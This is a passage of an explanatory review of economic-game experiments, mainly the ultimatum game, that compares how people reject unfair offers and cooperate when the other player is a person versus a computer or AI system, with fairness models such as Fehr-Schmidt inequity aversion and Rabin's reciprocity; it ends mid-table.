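# How people's fairness changes when the other party is a machine

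## The games, the fairness models and the kinds of machine

Economic games are short experiments in which people's choices determine how much real money they and another player take home. Economists and psychologists use them to study fairness because participants regularly give up money to punish someone who has treated them badly or reward someone who has treated them well. In most of these experiments both players are people, but in a smaller number the experimenters introduce a computer program, a robot or an AI system as the other player. Comparing the two cases helps to show how much people's fairness depends on the other player being a person.

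In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, for example keeping $8 of $10 and giving the other player $2. The other player can accept the split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. Rejecting this offer means giving up $2, whether a person or a computer made it. Yet in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey, 2003), participants who received the same split from both rejected the human's offer significantly more often. The computer has no intention behind its offer, does not mind being refused and has no use for the money. Theories of fairness, which were developed with human players in mind, differ over which of these facts should matter.

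### What the games measure

The exchange just described is the ultimatum game. A proposer who cared only about money would offer next to nothing, and a responder who cared only about money would take it. However, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt pooled results from several countries and found that 71 percent of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, and fewer than 4 percent gave less than a fifth. The rejection rate, the share of offers of a given size that responders turn down, measures how much people will pay to refuse unequal treatment. The offers are harder to interpret, since a generous proposer and a selfish one who fears rejection may both offer half.

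In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other cannot refuse the split, so any giving cannot come from fear of a refusal. In a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, about 20 percent of dictators gave nothing, about 20 percent gave half, and the rest gave something in between.

The remaining games are about cooperation. In these games, called social dilemmas, each player can gain by acting selfishly, but both do better if both cooperate. Payoffs vary between studies, so this section uses those from *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) as an example. In that study, a point was worth two cents.

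In their trust game, the first player can stop at once, which leaves both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The first player's choice measures trust, because letting the second player decide brings a gain only if the second player chooses the equal split. The second player's choice measures reciprocity. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so a selfish choice cannot be a precaution against being cheated.

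In the other three games, both players choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. Selfish play is called defection.

| Game (points to participant, partner) | Both cooperate | Only the participant defects | Only the partner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 70, 70 | 100, 0 | 0, 100 | 30, 30 |
| Chicken | 70, 70 | 100, 20 | 20, 100 | 0, 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 100, 100 | 50, 0 | 0, 50 | 50, 50 |

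In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. Cooperation therefore measures willingness to give up money, but it also depends on what the player expects the partner to do, since few people want to be the only one cooperating.

In Chicken, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by defecting than by cooperating if the partner cooperates. If the partner defects, however, cooperating earns 20 points and defecting earns nothing. Using both games therefore helps distinguish two reasons people might treat machines differently. Someone who expects machines to be selfish has reason to cooperate less with them in the Prisoner's Dilemma and more in Chicken, whereas someone who expects machines to cooperate and wants to profit from it will cooperate less in both.

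The Stag Hunt removes the temptation to defect against a cooperative partner, because cooperating then earns 100 points and defecting only 50. The game therefore measures whether people trust the partner enough to risk cooperating. It also detects rivalry, because a participant who expects cooperation and defects anyway gives up 50 points to finish ahead. One would expect this behavior if people simply wanted to beat the machine.

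### Inequity aversion

The most widely used fairness formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt. They assume that some people dislike unequal payoffs, and dislike them more when they are the one with less. For a player who earns x while the other earns y, utility is

U = x − alpha × max(y − x, 0) − beta × max(x − y, 0)

A person's utility is their own payoff, minus alpha times the amount they are behind, minus beta times the amount they are ahead. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that alpha is at least as large as beta, and that beta is at least zero but less than one. A person with a beta of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer partner. A person with a beta of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible.

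Rejecting the opening offer leaves both players with nothing, so its utility is zero. Accepting $2 while the proposer keeps $8 puts the responder $6 behind, for a utility of 2 − 6 × alpha. This is negative when alpha exceeds 1/3, so a responder with an alpha that high rejects the offer. An offer of $1 leaves the responder $8 behind, for a utility of 1 − 8 × alpha, so an alpha above 1/8 is enough for rejection. In general, a responder rejects any share smaller than alpha / (1 + 2 × alpha). This threshold stays below one half however large alpha is, so nobody rejects an equal split.

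Alpha can also be read as the price a person will pay to reduce the other's earnings. Rejecting a $2 offer costs the proposer $8, or $4 for each dollar the responder gives up, while rejecting a $1 offer costs the proposer $9 for the one dollar given up. Punishing low offers is therefore cheap, and even people who only mildly dislike earning less than the other will pay to do it.

To predict how a whole population would behave, Fehr and Schmidt chose a rough distribution that fitted earlier ultimatum games: 30 percent of people with an alpha of 0, 30 percent with 0.5, 30 percent with 1 and 10 percent with 4. With this distribution, 70 percent of responders would reject $2 out of $10, whereas Sanfey puts the usual rejection rate for offers of about that size nearer to half. The distribution is therefore only a rough description of human play, and Fehr and Schmidt described their test of it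 as crude.

Beta matters once a player is ahead. The second player in the trust game above can repay, which gives both players 70 points, or keep 100 points and leave the other with none. Keeping the points is worth 100 − 100 × beta, so repaying is better when beta exceeds 0.3. The same threshold holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma for someone certain that the partner will cooperate. In Chicken it rises to 0.375 because the exploited partner still gets 20 points. Fehr and Schmidt assigned 40 percent of people a beta of 0.6 and everyone else 0.25 or less, which implies that about 40 percent of second players would repay. Among Karpus and colleagues' human pairs, 75 percent did. Either people dislike being ahead more than that distribution implies, or they have another reason to repay.

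The formula also fits the dictator game poorly. Because the formula is linear, it predicts that a dictator will give half if beta is above 0.5 and nothing if beta is below 0.5, but most dictators in the 1994 experiment gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt address this by letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster as the lead widens, which makes the formula less simple.

### Intentions and guilt

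Inequity aversion depends only on who ends up with what, while intention-based reciprocity also depends on what the other player meant. In Rabin's (1993) *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, a player judges how kind the other is being by comparing what he gets with the midpoint between the most and the least that the other could have given him without wasting money. Giving more than the midpoint counts as kind, and giving less counts as unkind. Players gain from being kind to those who are kind to them and from hurting those who are unkind, and they weigh this gain against their own earnings.

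Rabin's model differs from the Fehr-Schmidt formula in two ways. First, a player's utility depends partly on his beliefs about what the other player is doing and what the other expects of him. Second, the size of the stakes matters. Rabin supposed that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar but that the vast majority would accept $1 million out of $10 million. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the acceptance threshold is the same share of the sum however large the sum is.

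Rabin's most relevant example for machines is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player has no choice but to cooperate. The other player receives exactly what a willing partner would have given. But in the model, a partner without alternatives cannot be kind, so the free player has no kindness to return and defects. Rabin writes that "you are not grateful to somebody who is simply doing what he must". A program that follows a list of moves fits that description fairly well.

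Rabin's model covers only two players who choose simultaneously. Fehr and Schmidt objected that, when applied to a Prisoner's Dilemma played in turns, it implies that the second player may cooperate even after the first has defected, which almost nobody does. Falk and Fischbacher's later *A theory of reciprocity* (2006) avoids this problem and makes kindness depend on both the fairness of the outcome and the intention behind it. The earlier working paper of the same title (Falk and Fischbacher, 2001) presented the theory as an explanation of why people respond differently to the same consequences in different settings.

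Fehr and Schmidt point out that their formula does not specify why alpha is positive, so alpha can reflect reactions to intentions as well as to outcomes. People who want to punish a bad intention will behave as if they disliked being behind, because they infer the intention from the unequal offer. Fehr and Schmidt cite a 1995 experiment by Blount in which either a proposer or a random device chose the offers. Some responders rejected unequal offers in both cases, but they held out for significantly more when a proposer had chosen. Fehr and Schmidt concluded that a person's alpha need not be the same in the two situations. An alpha measured between people may therefore already include some anger at the proposer's intentions, and it may not be the same when the proposer is a computer.

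A guilt-averse person dislikes leaving someone with less than she believes they expected. In the trust game, a guilt-averse second player who thinks the first player counted on getting 70 points feels bad about taking all 100. She would feel less bad if she thought the first player expected nothing. Rabin came close to this idea in a footnote. His formula oddly implies that a player who is being mean grows happier the nicer the victim is, and he conceded that such a player would more likely feel guilty. Guilt in this technical sense differs from the guilt that participants report on a questionnaire after the game.

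### What the models imply for a machine

Suppose a participant is convinced that the partner has no intentions, no feelings and no use for money. Under Rabin's model, there is no kindness or unkindness without intentions, so the participant plays for money. She accepts the computer's $2 and takes the 100 points in the trust game. Under Falk and Fischbacher's theory, an unequal outcome can count as unfair even when nobody intended it, so we would expect fewer rejections than with a human proposer, but not necessarily none.

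Guilt aversion also implies that people will take the 100 points, since a machine without expectations cannot feel let down. In the ultimatum game, however, it predicts the opposite of the other theories. A responder who rejects an offer disappoints a human proposer who was counting on $8, but not a program. If guilt were all that mattered, people would reject computers' offers more readily than humans' offers. Guilt aversion may help explain why people exploit cooperative machines, but it cannot explain why Sanfey's participants were more lenient with the computer.

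Inequity aversion makes two predictions, depending on whether the participant counts the machine's points as earnings. If she does, an alpha above 1/3 leads her to reject $2 from a computer, just as she would from a person. If she does not, both inequity penalties disappear and only her own payoff matters. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people compare themselves with the other participants in the experiment, who enter the laboratory as equals, and they say that whom people compare themselves with is ultimately an empirical question. Giving the machine's earnings a reduced weight could fit almost any rejection rate between the two extremes, but only after someone had measured that rate. The same limit applies to any beta estimated from play with AI.

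A machine's earnings may go to a person or institution, called the beneficiary. If participants know there is a beneficiary, inequity aversion applies again, even though the machine itself wants nothing, because taking money from the machine means taking it from the beneficiary.

### The kinds of machine

Experimenters have used "computer" or "AI" for very different things. The simplest is a random device, which sets an offer by chance. In Blount's experiment, the device removed the intention behind the offer, but a human proposer still had an interest in the money. A fixed script is a list of moves the experimenter writes in advance. Sanfey's computer followed one that offered equal splits half the time. A scripted proposer like this usually removes both the intention and the person who would receive the proposer's share, which makes it harder to tell which of them mattered.

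Other programs take their moves from data on human play. Karpus and colleagues first recorded how often people cooperated with each other in each game, then set their program to cooperate at the same rate. A learning algorithm adjusts its moves to what its partner does, which has an effect only over repeated rounds. A robot has a body and sometimes a voice, but may choose its moves by any of these methods. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that replies in words, can haggle, make promises and give reasons for an offer. The partner in the 2021 experiments was not a language model, and participants who have since used one may picture something different when they read the word "AI".

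Participants see only a move and a description, not the program, so what they imagine about the machine matters. The theories above depend on beliefs about intentions, expectations and earnings. In Sanfey's experiment, even the "human" offers followed a predetermined algorithm, so the human and computer offers were identical and only participants' beliefs about the source differed. Karpus and colleagues told participants that their partner was "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices" and that its developers wanted it to be sensitive to outcomes much as people are. They regard this description as free of deception, but a participant could easily infer more deliberation from it than goes into a program that reproduces recorded frequencies. Most participants also learned only that their own points would become money, and had to guess what happened to the AI's points.

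People's beliefs about what a machine is are distinct from their expectations of what it will do. A low rate of cooperation with a machine could mean that people expect it to defect, or that they expect it to cooperate and see no reason to reciprocate. To distinguish these explanations, Karpus and colleagues asked participants in most of their games to predict their partner's choice as well as make their own.

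An experiment's design can also alter its result. Sanfey's 19 participants each played ten rounds with human partners and ten with a computer, in random order. This design shows whether a given person treats the two kinds of partner differently. It also needs fewer participants, because a responder with a high alpha has it in both conditions. But it makes the contrast obvious to participants. Someone who sees a photograph of a person in one round and a picture of a computer in the next may conclude that the difference is supposed to matter, or may start judging each offer against the one before.

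Karpus and colleagues had each person play one game, once, with one kind of partner, and aimed for 100 people in each role. Nothing prompted these participants to compare humans with machines, and some may have treated the AI by default as just another player. If so, separate groups would show a smaller difference than a direct comparison would. The groups may also not be alike. Of the 5,618 people who logged in, 1,975 finished. Most of the others failed a comprehension test, but some dropped out because no human partner was available, which could happen only in the groups assigned to play with people. Neither study used both designs, so neither can show how much its design affected its result.

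## Rejecting unfair offers from a computer

Theories in which intentions matter predict that people will turn down fewer unfair offers from a computer than from a person. The best-known experiment found this, and a later one found a gap of about the same size. Other experiments found little or no difference. Most of the experiments, regardless of result, tested only a few dozen people.

### Experiments that found a gap

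Before scanning, Sanfey introduced each of his 19 participants to ten people and said that the participant would play one round with each. He also said that no partner would learn how the participant had answered the others, so participants had no reason to refuse a low offer just to look tough to the next proposer.

In the scripted offers that followed, the people and the computer each offered the participant $5 of the $10 five times, $3 once, $2 twice and $1 twice.

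Participants accepted every equal split and nearly every $3 offer. Acceptance rates for offers from people and from the computer differed at the lowest amounts, $2 (p = 0.003) and $1 (p = 0.02).

These values also give a rough idea of the gap's size. With 19 participants and two offers of each amount from each kind of partner, there were 38 answers to a person's $2 offer and 38 to a computer's. If Sanfey ran his tests on the individual answers, the values imply that participants rejected the human offers more often by roughly 30 percentage points at $2 and 25 points at $1. In that case, the p-values are only approximate, because this kind of test treats all the answers as independent, although each person gave several.

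Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Money talks*, ran a similar experiment to test whether larger sums make people more tolerant of unfairness. Their 28 participants answered 24 offers in a scanner, half supposedly from people and half from a computer. This time the people were anonymous, identified only by a code such as P01. The researchers told participants that earlier participants had submitted the human proposals and that a program generated the computer's at random, but they had set all the offers themselves.

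Each offer was either half or a fifth of the total, and was either small (4 to 6 yuan, less than a dollar) or large (400 to 600 yuan, about $64 to $96). An offer of 400 yuan could be half of 800 or a fifth of 2,000, so the researchers could separate the effect of unfairness from the effect of the amount.

Participants rejected 34 percent of the human offers and 18 percent of the computer's. These averages understate the gap for unfair offers, because half of all offers were equal splits, which people almost always accept. When the offer was a fifth of the total, participants rejected 60 percent of offers from people and 34 percent from the computer. This 26-point gap is close to the one implied by Sanfey's tests, even though the participants in Zhou, Wang and colleagues' study never met the proposers or saw their faces.

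People did reject unfair offers less often when the sums were larger. Averaged over both kinds of proposer, the rejection rate fell from 56 percent at the low amounts to 38 percent at the high ones. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen had found the same tendency in a 2004 meta-analysis, which statistically combined results from 37 papers on the ultimatum game. Participants in *Money talks* rated an offer of a fifth of the money as about equally unfair at both levels, so the larger sums seem to have changed how much they would pay to refuse an offer rather than what they considered fair.

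The gap between human and computer proposers did not vary significantly with the amount. However, participants saw only three offers for each combination of proposer, amount and fairness, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change.

Participants gave up money to reject 34 percent of the computer's unfair offers, even though they believed that a random process had generated them. That rate falls between the zero that Rabin's model implies and the 60 percent that inequity aversion implies if people count the computer's share as earnings. But the rate is an average, and some participants may have treated human and computer proposers alike while others accepted whatever the computer offered.

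### Experiments that did not

*Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (Alexopoulos, Pfabigan and colleagues, 2013) added a third player who received a share of the money but had no say. The researchers seated 18 pairs of students in the same room, with one student in each pair as the responder and the other as the powerless player. If the responder rejected an offer, all three players got nothing.

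Each responder answered 324 offers to divide 12, 15 or 18 euros. The computer made half of the offers, and the other half came from people whose proposals the researchers had collected beforehand. Responders saw these people's photographs and completed questionnaires.

On average, responders accepted 52 percent of the human offers and 53 percent of the computer's. The next table shows acceptance rates by who received an unfair share, which meant less than 15 percent of the total. A fair share was a third.

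| Who received an unfair share | Median acceptance, human proposer | Median acceptance, computer proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither recipient | 100% | 100% |
| Both recipients | 0% | 2% |
| Only the responder | 33% | 29% |
| Only the powerless player | 52% | 67% |

The second and third rows are the closest to Sanfey's low offers, because the responder received very little. In these rows, responders were no more lenient with the computer than with a person. When both recipients received an unfair share, the typical responder rejected nearly every offer, whether it came from a person or a computer.

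The only visible difference is in the last row, where the responder received a fair share and had to give it up to object to the treatment of someone else. Responders seem to have been somewhat less willing to do this when the proposer was a computer. This is at most weak evidence, because acceptance rates varied widely (the middle half of responders ranged from 24 to 97 percent for both kinds of proposer) and Alexopoulos and colleagues did not report a test of the difference.

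Alexopoulos and colleagues pointed out that the computer's offers in their game still affected another person, so the result does not directly contradict Sanfey's. A responder who rejected one of these offers took money from the powerless player, who sat about a meter away. Concern for that player may well have influenced some decisions, but it cannot explain why responders refused offers that were unfair to both of them, since refusing left both worse off and no human proposer lost anything.

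There is other evidence that people refuse unequal splits that nobody chose. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Civai and colleagues in which a random number generator divided money between two players. Participants still rejected unequal offers, even when they were deciding for someone else and had no money at stake.

Baker, Cabrera and Joy (2014), in *No Fair! Ultimatum Game rejection rates for human-computer interactions*, tested a more social machine. Participants chatted online with a partner they believed to be either a person or an artificially intelligent agent, then received an offer of $2 out of $10. According to Baker and colleagues, the data suggested that people would rather lose the $2 than let the agent "keep" the other $8, even when the agent was very obviously artificial.

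This evidence is much weaker than that from the other experiments. Baker and colleagues called their data preliminary, and their abstract gives neither a rejection rate nor the number of participants. The result also does not show that people rejected the agent's offers as often as a person's. In *Money talks*, people rejected a third of the computer's unfair offers, and there was still a large gap between that rate and the rate for a person's offers.

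### Reactions in the brain and the skin

Sanfey thought participants rejected more of the human offers because those offers made them angrier. His evidence came from the anterior insula, a brain region that becomes active during pain, disgust and anger. Unfair offers from people produced more activity there than the same offers from the computer (p = 0.02 on the left side and 0.03 on the right). They also produced more activity than low payments did in ten additional rounds, in which participants received money just for pressing a button, so the reaction was not only disappointment at a small sum.

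Among the unfair human offers, $1 produced more insula activity than $2. Participants whose insula reacted more strongly also rejected more of these offers, with a correlation of 0.45 on the right side. With only 19 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.75, so the relationship could be strong or barely exist. Sanfey calculated the correlation only for human offers, and he did not test whether the insula's different reactions to human and computer proposers explain the gap in rejections.

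The insula also becomes active when people are hungry, thirsty or generally aroused, so its activity does not prove that anyone was angry. In 2006, researchers looked for confirmation by measuring the skin conductance of 30 students during the game. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, so it is a measure of emotional arousal. It was higher for unfair offers and was associated with rejecting them, but only when the offers came from people. This supports the idea that a person's unfair offer upsets responders more than a computer's, but it does not show whether they felt anger or some other strong emotion.

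Sanfey also suggested that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in pursuing goals and controlling impulses, represents the wish to earn money and competes with the insula. Later work does not fit this well. Zhou, Wang and colleagues report that researchers who temporarily suppressed the right side of this region concluded that it helps people make the fair choice, which in this game means rejecting an unfair offer. If so, it would be a mistake to interpret the scans as a contest between anger in the insula, which leads people to reject offers, and calculation in the prefrontal cortex, which leads them to accept.

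Alexopoulos and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp to measure the medial frontal negativity, a dip in voltage about a quarter of a second after an event that is usually larger when the event is bad. Responders showed the largest dip when a person offered little to both recipients. None of the comparisons for the computer's offers was statistically significant. Alexopoulos and colleagues suggested that the proposer's intentions influence people's first reaction to an offer but do not necessarily determine whether they accept it.

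The suggestion is plausible, but the analysis does not quite establish it. The researchers tested human and computer offers separately, and finding a significant effect for one but not the other does not show that the two effects differ, particularly with only 16 responders left after they excluded two pairs with poor recordings. The responders also rejected the computer's unfair offers about as often as people's, so a difference in brain activity need not lead to a difference in choices.

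### Language models as proposers

The computers in these experiments were much simpler than the AI systems people now use. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, as a bargaining partner and told participants which model it was. They split 78 participants into three groups of 26. The first group played ten rounds with other people. The second played ten rounds with the model and knew that its points would not count toward anyone's payment. The third also played with the model, but its earnings could affect another participant's pay.

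In each round, one side proposed how to divide 100 points. When an opening offer gave them less than half the points, people accepted it 85.3 percent of the time from other people and 86.0 percent of the time from the model. These rates are nearly the same, but the game and the offers were both milder than in the earlier experiments.

A responder who rejected the first offer could make a counteroffer, but any points she earned in that second stage were worth only 40 percent of their original value. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 points in 128 of 130 cases. A responder who refused those 40 points had to get all 100 in the second stage just to break even, and she earned less money if she got any fewer. Participants in this group still refused 18 offers.

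However, 40 out of 100 is a typical offer, not an insulting one. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average offer between people was 40 percent, and responders rejected 16 percent of all offers. Fu and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about ordinary bargaining, where rejection is rare whoever makes the offer.

Fu and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about unfair offers, the kind that produced the earlier gap. In *Money talks*, the rejection rate for unfair offers was a little over 40 percent lower when they came from the computer. The same proportional drop in Fu and colleagues' game would have reduced rejections from about 15 percent to 8 percent. Even if we treat every decision as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval around the difference extends roughly nine points in either direction, so the data are compatible with a drop of that size.

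Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Borthakur and colleagues in which people played the ultimatum game repeatedly. Participants rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from people, which is the opposite of Sanfey's finding, and rejected advantageous offers from the AI less often. The difference from Sanfey's result may be because rejecting an offer in a repeated game can lead to a better one later, and people may expect an AI to adjust. Fu and colleagues also describe a one-shot game by Ozkes and colleagues, in which participants did not distinguish strongly between human and algorithmic opponents overall.

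PsyPost (2026) reported that a much larger project by Dvorak and colleagues recruited over 3,000 people for five games, including the ultimatum game. Fu and colleagues cite the project's finding that proposers offered less when a language model decided on the responder's behalf. Those proposers may have expected the model to accept almost anything, or may have felt less obliged to be fair. This finding is separate from the rejection gap, which concerns how people respond when a machine makes the offer.

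### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can isolate the cause.

| Experiment | Responders | Offers per responder | Same people faced both proposers | Description of the machine | Rejection of unfair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanfey | 19 | 20 | Yes | A computer partner | Fewer from the computer at $2 and $1 |
| Zhou, Wang and colleagues | 28 | 24 | Yes | A program making random offers | 60% from people, 34% from the computer |
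| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 18 | 324 | Yes | A computer that "gets" a share | No clear difference when the responder was treated unfairly |
| Fu and colleagues | 26 in each group | About 5 opening offers | No | GPT-5.4 | 15% from people, 14% from the model |

Chance is a plausible explanation, because with so few people, one experiment can overstate a gap and another can miss it. Chance alone is less likely to have produced the gap in *Money talks*, where the difference between the two proposers was statistically very clear (p < 0.001). Sanfey's participants had also shown the same pattern in another laboratory 11 years earlier.

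It is hard to see how deception would create a gap between responses to human and computer offers, although it seems to fit the pattern of results. The two experiments that found a gap, Sanfey's and *Money talks*, used "human" offers written by the researchers, while Alexopoulos and colleagues and Fu and colleagues used offers from real people. But a participant who suspected that the researchers had written all the offers would have no reason to be angrier at the supposedly human ones. Suspicion should make the two conditions more alike, in which case the true gap in both experiments would be larger than the measured one.

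Responders in the first two experiments faced human and computer proposers in the same session, and the obvious contrast between them could have enlarged the gap. That would also fit with Fu and colleagues finding no difference between separate groups. But Alexopoulos and colleagues also mixed the two proposers, and their responders treated unfair offers from both about the same, so mixing is evidently not enough to produce a gap.

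The number of offers is a more promising explanation for Alexopoulos and colleagues' result. Their responders made 324 decisions and were paid for only four, so each offer had about a 1 in 80 chance of counting. Refusing an offer of 2 euros cost about 2.5 cents on average. Under these conditions, it makes sense to adopt a simple rule, such as refusing anything far below a third of the total, and stop paying attention to who made the offer.

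The display may have encouraged this too. Sanfey's participants saw the proposer's photograph or a picture of a computer for six seconds before every offer. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' experiment, the photographs appeared only during the breaks between blocks of 54 offers. During play, only a name or the word "computer" in a line of text distinguished the proposers. No one has tested this explanation within the experiment, but it would account for the near-identical acceptance rates and the almost automatic rejection of very low offers.

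How the computer was presented to participants probably mattered too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues described its offers as random. Blount's experiment with a random device showed that people are more lenient toward chance even when no computer is involved, so part of the gap in *Money talks* may be leniency toward chance rather than toward computers. By contrast, Alexopoulos and colleagues displayed sentences such as "The computer gets 4€", which present the computer as someone who takes a share. Baker and colleagues went further and let participants chat with the machine first. People were least forgiving where the machine looked most like another player, as one would expect if they judge an offer by who seems to be behind it. But there was only one experiment for each description, so this pattern, noticed after the fact, is weak evidence for that explanation.

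### The size and reliability of the gap

Reviews of the wider literature often describe the difference between human and computer partners as well established. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 review of 90 experiments with computer players, found that people generally act more selfishly and more rationally toward computers than toward humans. In the ultimatum game, that would mean accepting more low offers from computers. Swiderska, Krumhuber and Kappas (2019) likewise wrote in *Behavioral and Physiological Responses to Computers in the Ultimatum Game* that earlier studies of decision-making suggest clear differences.

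A newer meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), gives reason for more caution. It combined 146 studies in which people interacted with either a person or an artificial agent that performed equally well. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the number of standard deviations between two averages.

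For what they called strategic economic behavior, the difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.18 in the same direction to 0.01 in the opposite direction. The data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. In *Money talks*, the difference in rejections of unfair offers was about 0.8 standard deviations.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues' figure measures something broader than the rejection gap. It pools 24 results from 13 studies and covers any deliberate choice in a game where each player's earnings depend on the other's decision. That could include both accepting a low offer and cooperating with a partner, and opposite effects in different games could cancel out. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate the rejection gap, but it does suggest that a large effect in one kind of game may not hold in others.

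Their results for prosocial behavior were very different. Across nine studies, people were 0.65 standard deviations less generous or helpful toward artificial agents, for example sharing less in dictator games. The evidence that people give less to machines is thus considerably stronger than the evidence that they punish machines less, at least by rejecting offers.

The evidence that people reject fewer unfair offers from computers is strongest for two-player games in which the responder is offered 10 or 20 percent and faces both human and computer proposers. In two such experiments, with 47 participants in total, the rejection rate was roughly 25 to 30 percentage points lower for computers. I would not extend the claim to three-player games or to offers of around 40 percent. The evidence on very low offers from language models is thin, and some of it points the other way. People still gave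 up money to reject some of the computer's offers in nearly every experiment described here.

A better test could be modest in size. Each participant would receive a single offer of a fifth of the total, from either a person or a machine. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap measured in *Money talks*, researchers would need about 57 people in each group. If the true gap were half as large, they would need about 230 per group.

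## Intention and the wish to punish a machine

People reject fewer unfair offers from computers, and the usual explanation is that an offer is insulting only if someone chose to make it. A person who offers $2 out of $10 could have offered $5, so the responder gives up the $2 to punish the proposer. The same offer is not an insult when a program draws it at random. If this explanation is right, people should also be lenient toward a human proposer who had no choice, and they may not be lenient toward an AI that appears to consider its options and then keeps most of the money.

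### Offers that nobody chose

In a 1995 experiment, published as *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, Blount varied who decided how to split $10: a proposer who stood to keep the rest, a neutral third party who gained nothing either way, or a random device. In every condition, another participant was due to receive the rest, so a rejection always cost someone the same amount.

The smallest offer participants said they would accept averaged $2.91 when the proposer had decided the offer, $2.08 when the neutral party had, and $1.20 when the device had.

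If people cared only about who ends up with what, these three amounts would be the same. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a responder who holds out for $2.91 has an alpha (the weight a person puts on getting less than the other party) of about 0.70, compared with about 0.36 at $2.08 and about 0.16 at $1.20. People therefore behaved as if they minded the same inequality less than a quarter as much when nobody had chosen it.

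About half of the drop came between the proposer and neutral-party conditions, even though a person made the choice in both. Responders seem to have reacted to the proposer's greed as well as to the fact that someone had decided. A program with no use for money cannot be greedy in the ordinary sense, so people might treat its offers somewhat like the neutral party's, even if they believe the program chose those offers.

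In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher kept the proposer human and varied the choices available to him. Each proposer had two options, one of which was always to keep 8 points out of 10 and offer 2. Responders rejected this offer 44 percent of the time when the other option was an equal split, 27 percent when it was to keep 2 points and offer 8, and 9 percent when it was to keep all 10.

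When the proposer had no choice because both options were the same 8–2 split, responders rejected 18 percent of the offers. That is 26 percentage points fewer than when the proposer could have split the money equally. *Money talks* found a gap of the same size between offers from people and offers from a computer. Taking away a person's choice can therefore reduce rejections about as much as replacing the person with a program. The match is partly luck, since the two experiments used different games and populations, but it shows that leniency toward a computer may have nothing to do with its being a machine.

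The same three economists also tested whether intentions matter for kindness. In *Testing Theories of Fairness* (2008), both players started with 12 points. The first player could take up to 6 points from the second player or give them up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any gift. The second player could then reward the first, point for point, or spend points to punish, with each point spent removing three from the first player. In one treatment the first player chose the move, and in the other a dice roll determined it, with odds that resembled the choices people make.

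When a person chose the move, all of the second players rewarded or punished at least some of the possible moves. When dice determined the move, 30 percent never did either, and responses were weaker on average. Intentions therefore affected both rewards and punishments.

However, 70 percent of the second players still took or gave points when a roll of the dice had determined the first player's move. Rabin's model, in which kindness requires a choice, cannot explain this behavior, and inequity aversion with a fixed alpha and beta cannot explain why the response became weaker. Falk and Fischbacher's theory, which combines outcomes and intentions, fits both results.

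### An AI that appears to choose

Dice plainly have no intentions, but with an AI system, participants have to judge for themselves whether it chose its offer. People who are lenient toward an AI may therefore think it did not choose, or they may think it did but see it as a different kind of player.

BlueSky Education's press release *People act more rationally when interacting with AI, new research finds* describes an experiment that seems to show the latter. Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, behavioral scientists at University College Dublin, had participants respond to an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar. Participants who believed the offer came from an AI accepted it significantly more often than those who believed it came from a person.

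The researchers found that people see AI as more rational than humans. Someone who believes this probably does not see the AI's offer as an accident. The researchers suggest that participants may have adjusted to a partner they believed to be highly logical. If so, they accepted the 10 cents because they thought the game called for calculation, and they might have done the same with a human they considered equally calculating. The press release reports the direction of the difference but not its size, so this is weak evidence about how much such beliefs matter.

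A much larger project found no such leniency. Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (*Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, 2026) reports a pilot study showing that people consider machines capable of wrongdoing and punish them for it, followed by four main studies and a supplementary one. According to Dolan's *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (2026), the more than 6,000 participants became just as angry at an unfair algorithm as at an unfair person and retaliated just as often, at a cost to themselves.

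With a sample this large, the researchers are unlikely to have missed a gap like the one in the early experiments. If the 6,000 people were spread evenly over the six studies, each study could compare 500 people facing a human with 500 facing a machine, which would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points. With only 100 people in each group, a study would have the same chance of detecting a difference of 20 points. Sanfey's results and *Money talks* both imply gaps of 25 points or more at the lowest offers.

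The finding about anger is also hard to reconcile with Sanfey's explanation that people reject fewer of a computer's offers because those offers make them less angry. Participants in 2003 may have had less reason to think of a computer as responsible for anything. By 2026, many people had dealt with systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets medical care first. Eng and Yam had such systems in mind. Their experiments may also have encouraged participants to think of the machine as an offender, whereas the Dublin participants seem to have thought of their machine as a calculator.

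The next table separates the two questions, whether the source of the offer was human and whether it appeared to choose.

| Source of the offer | Human | Appears to choose | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer who keeps the rest (Blount) | Yes | Yes | Held out for $2.91 of $10 |
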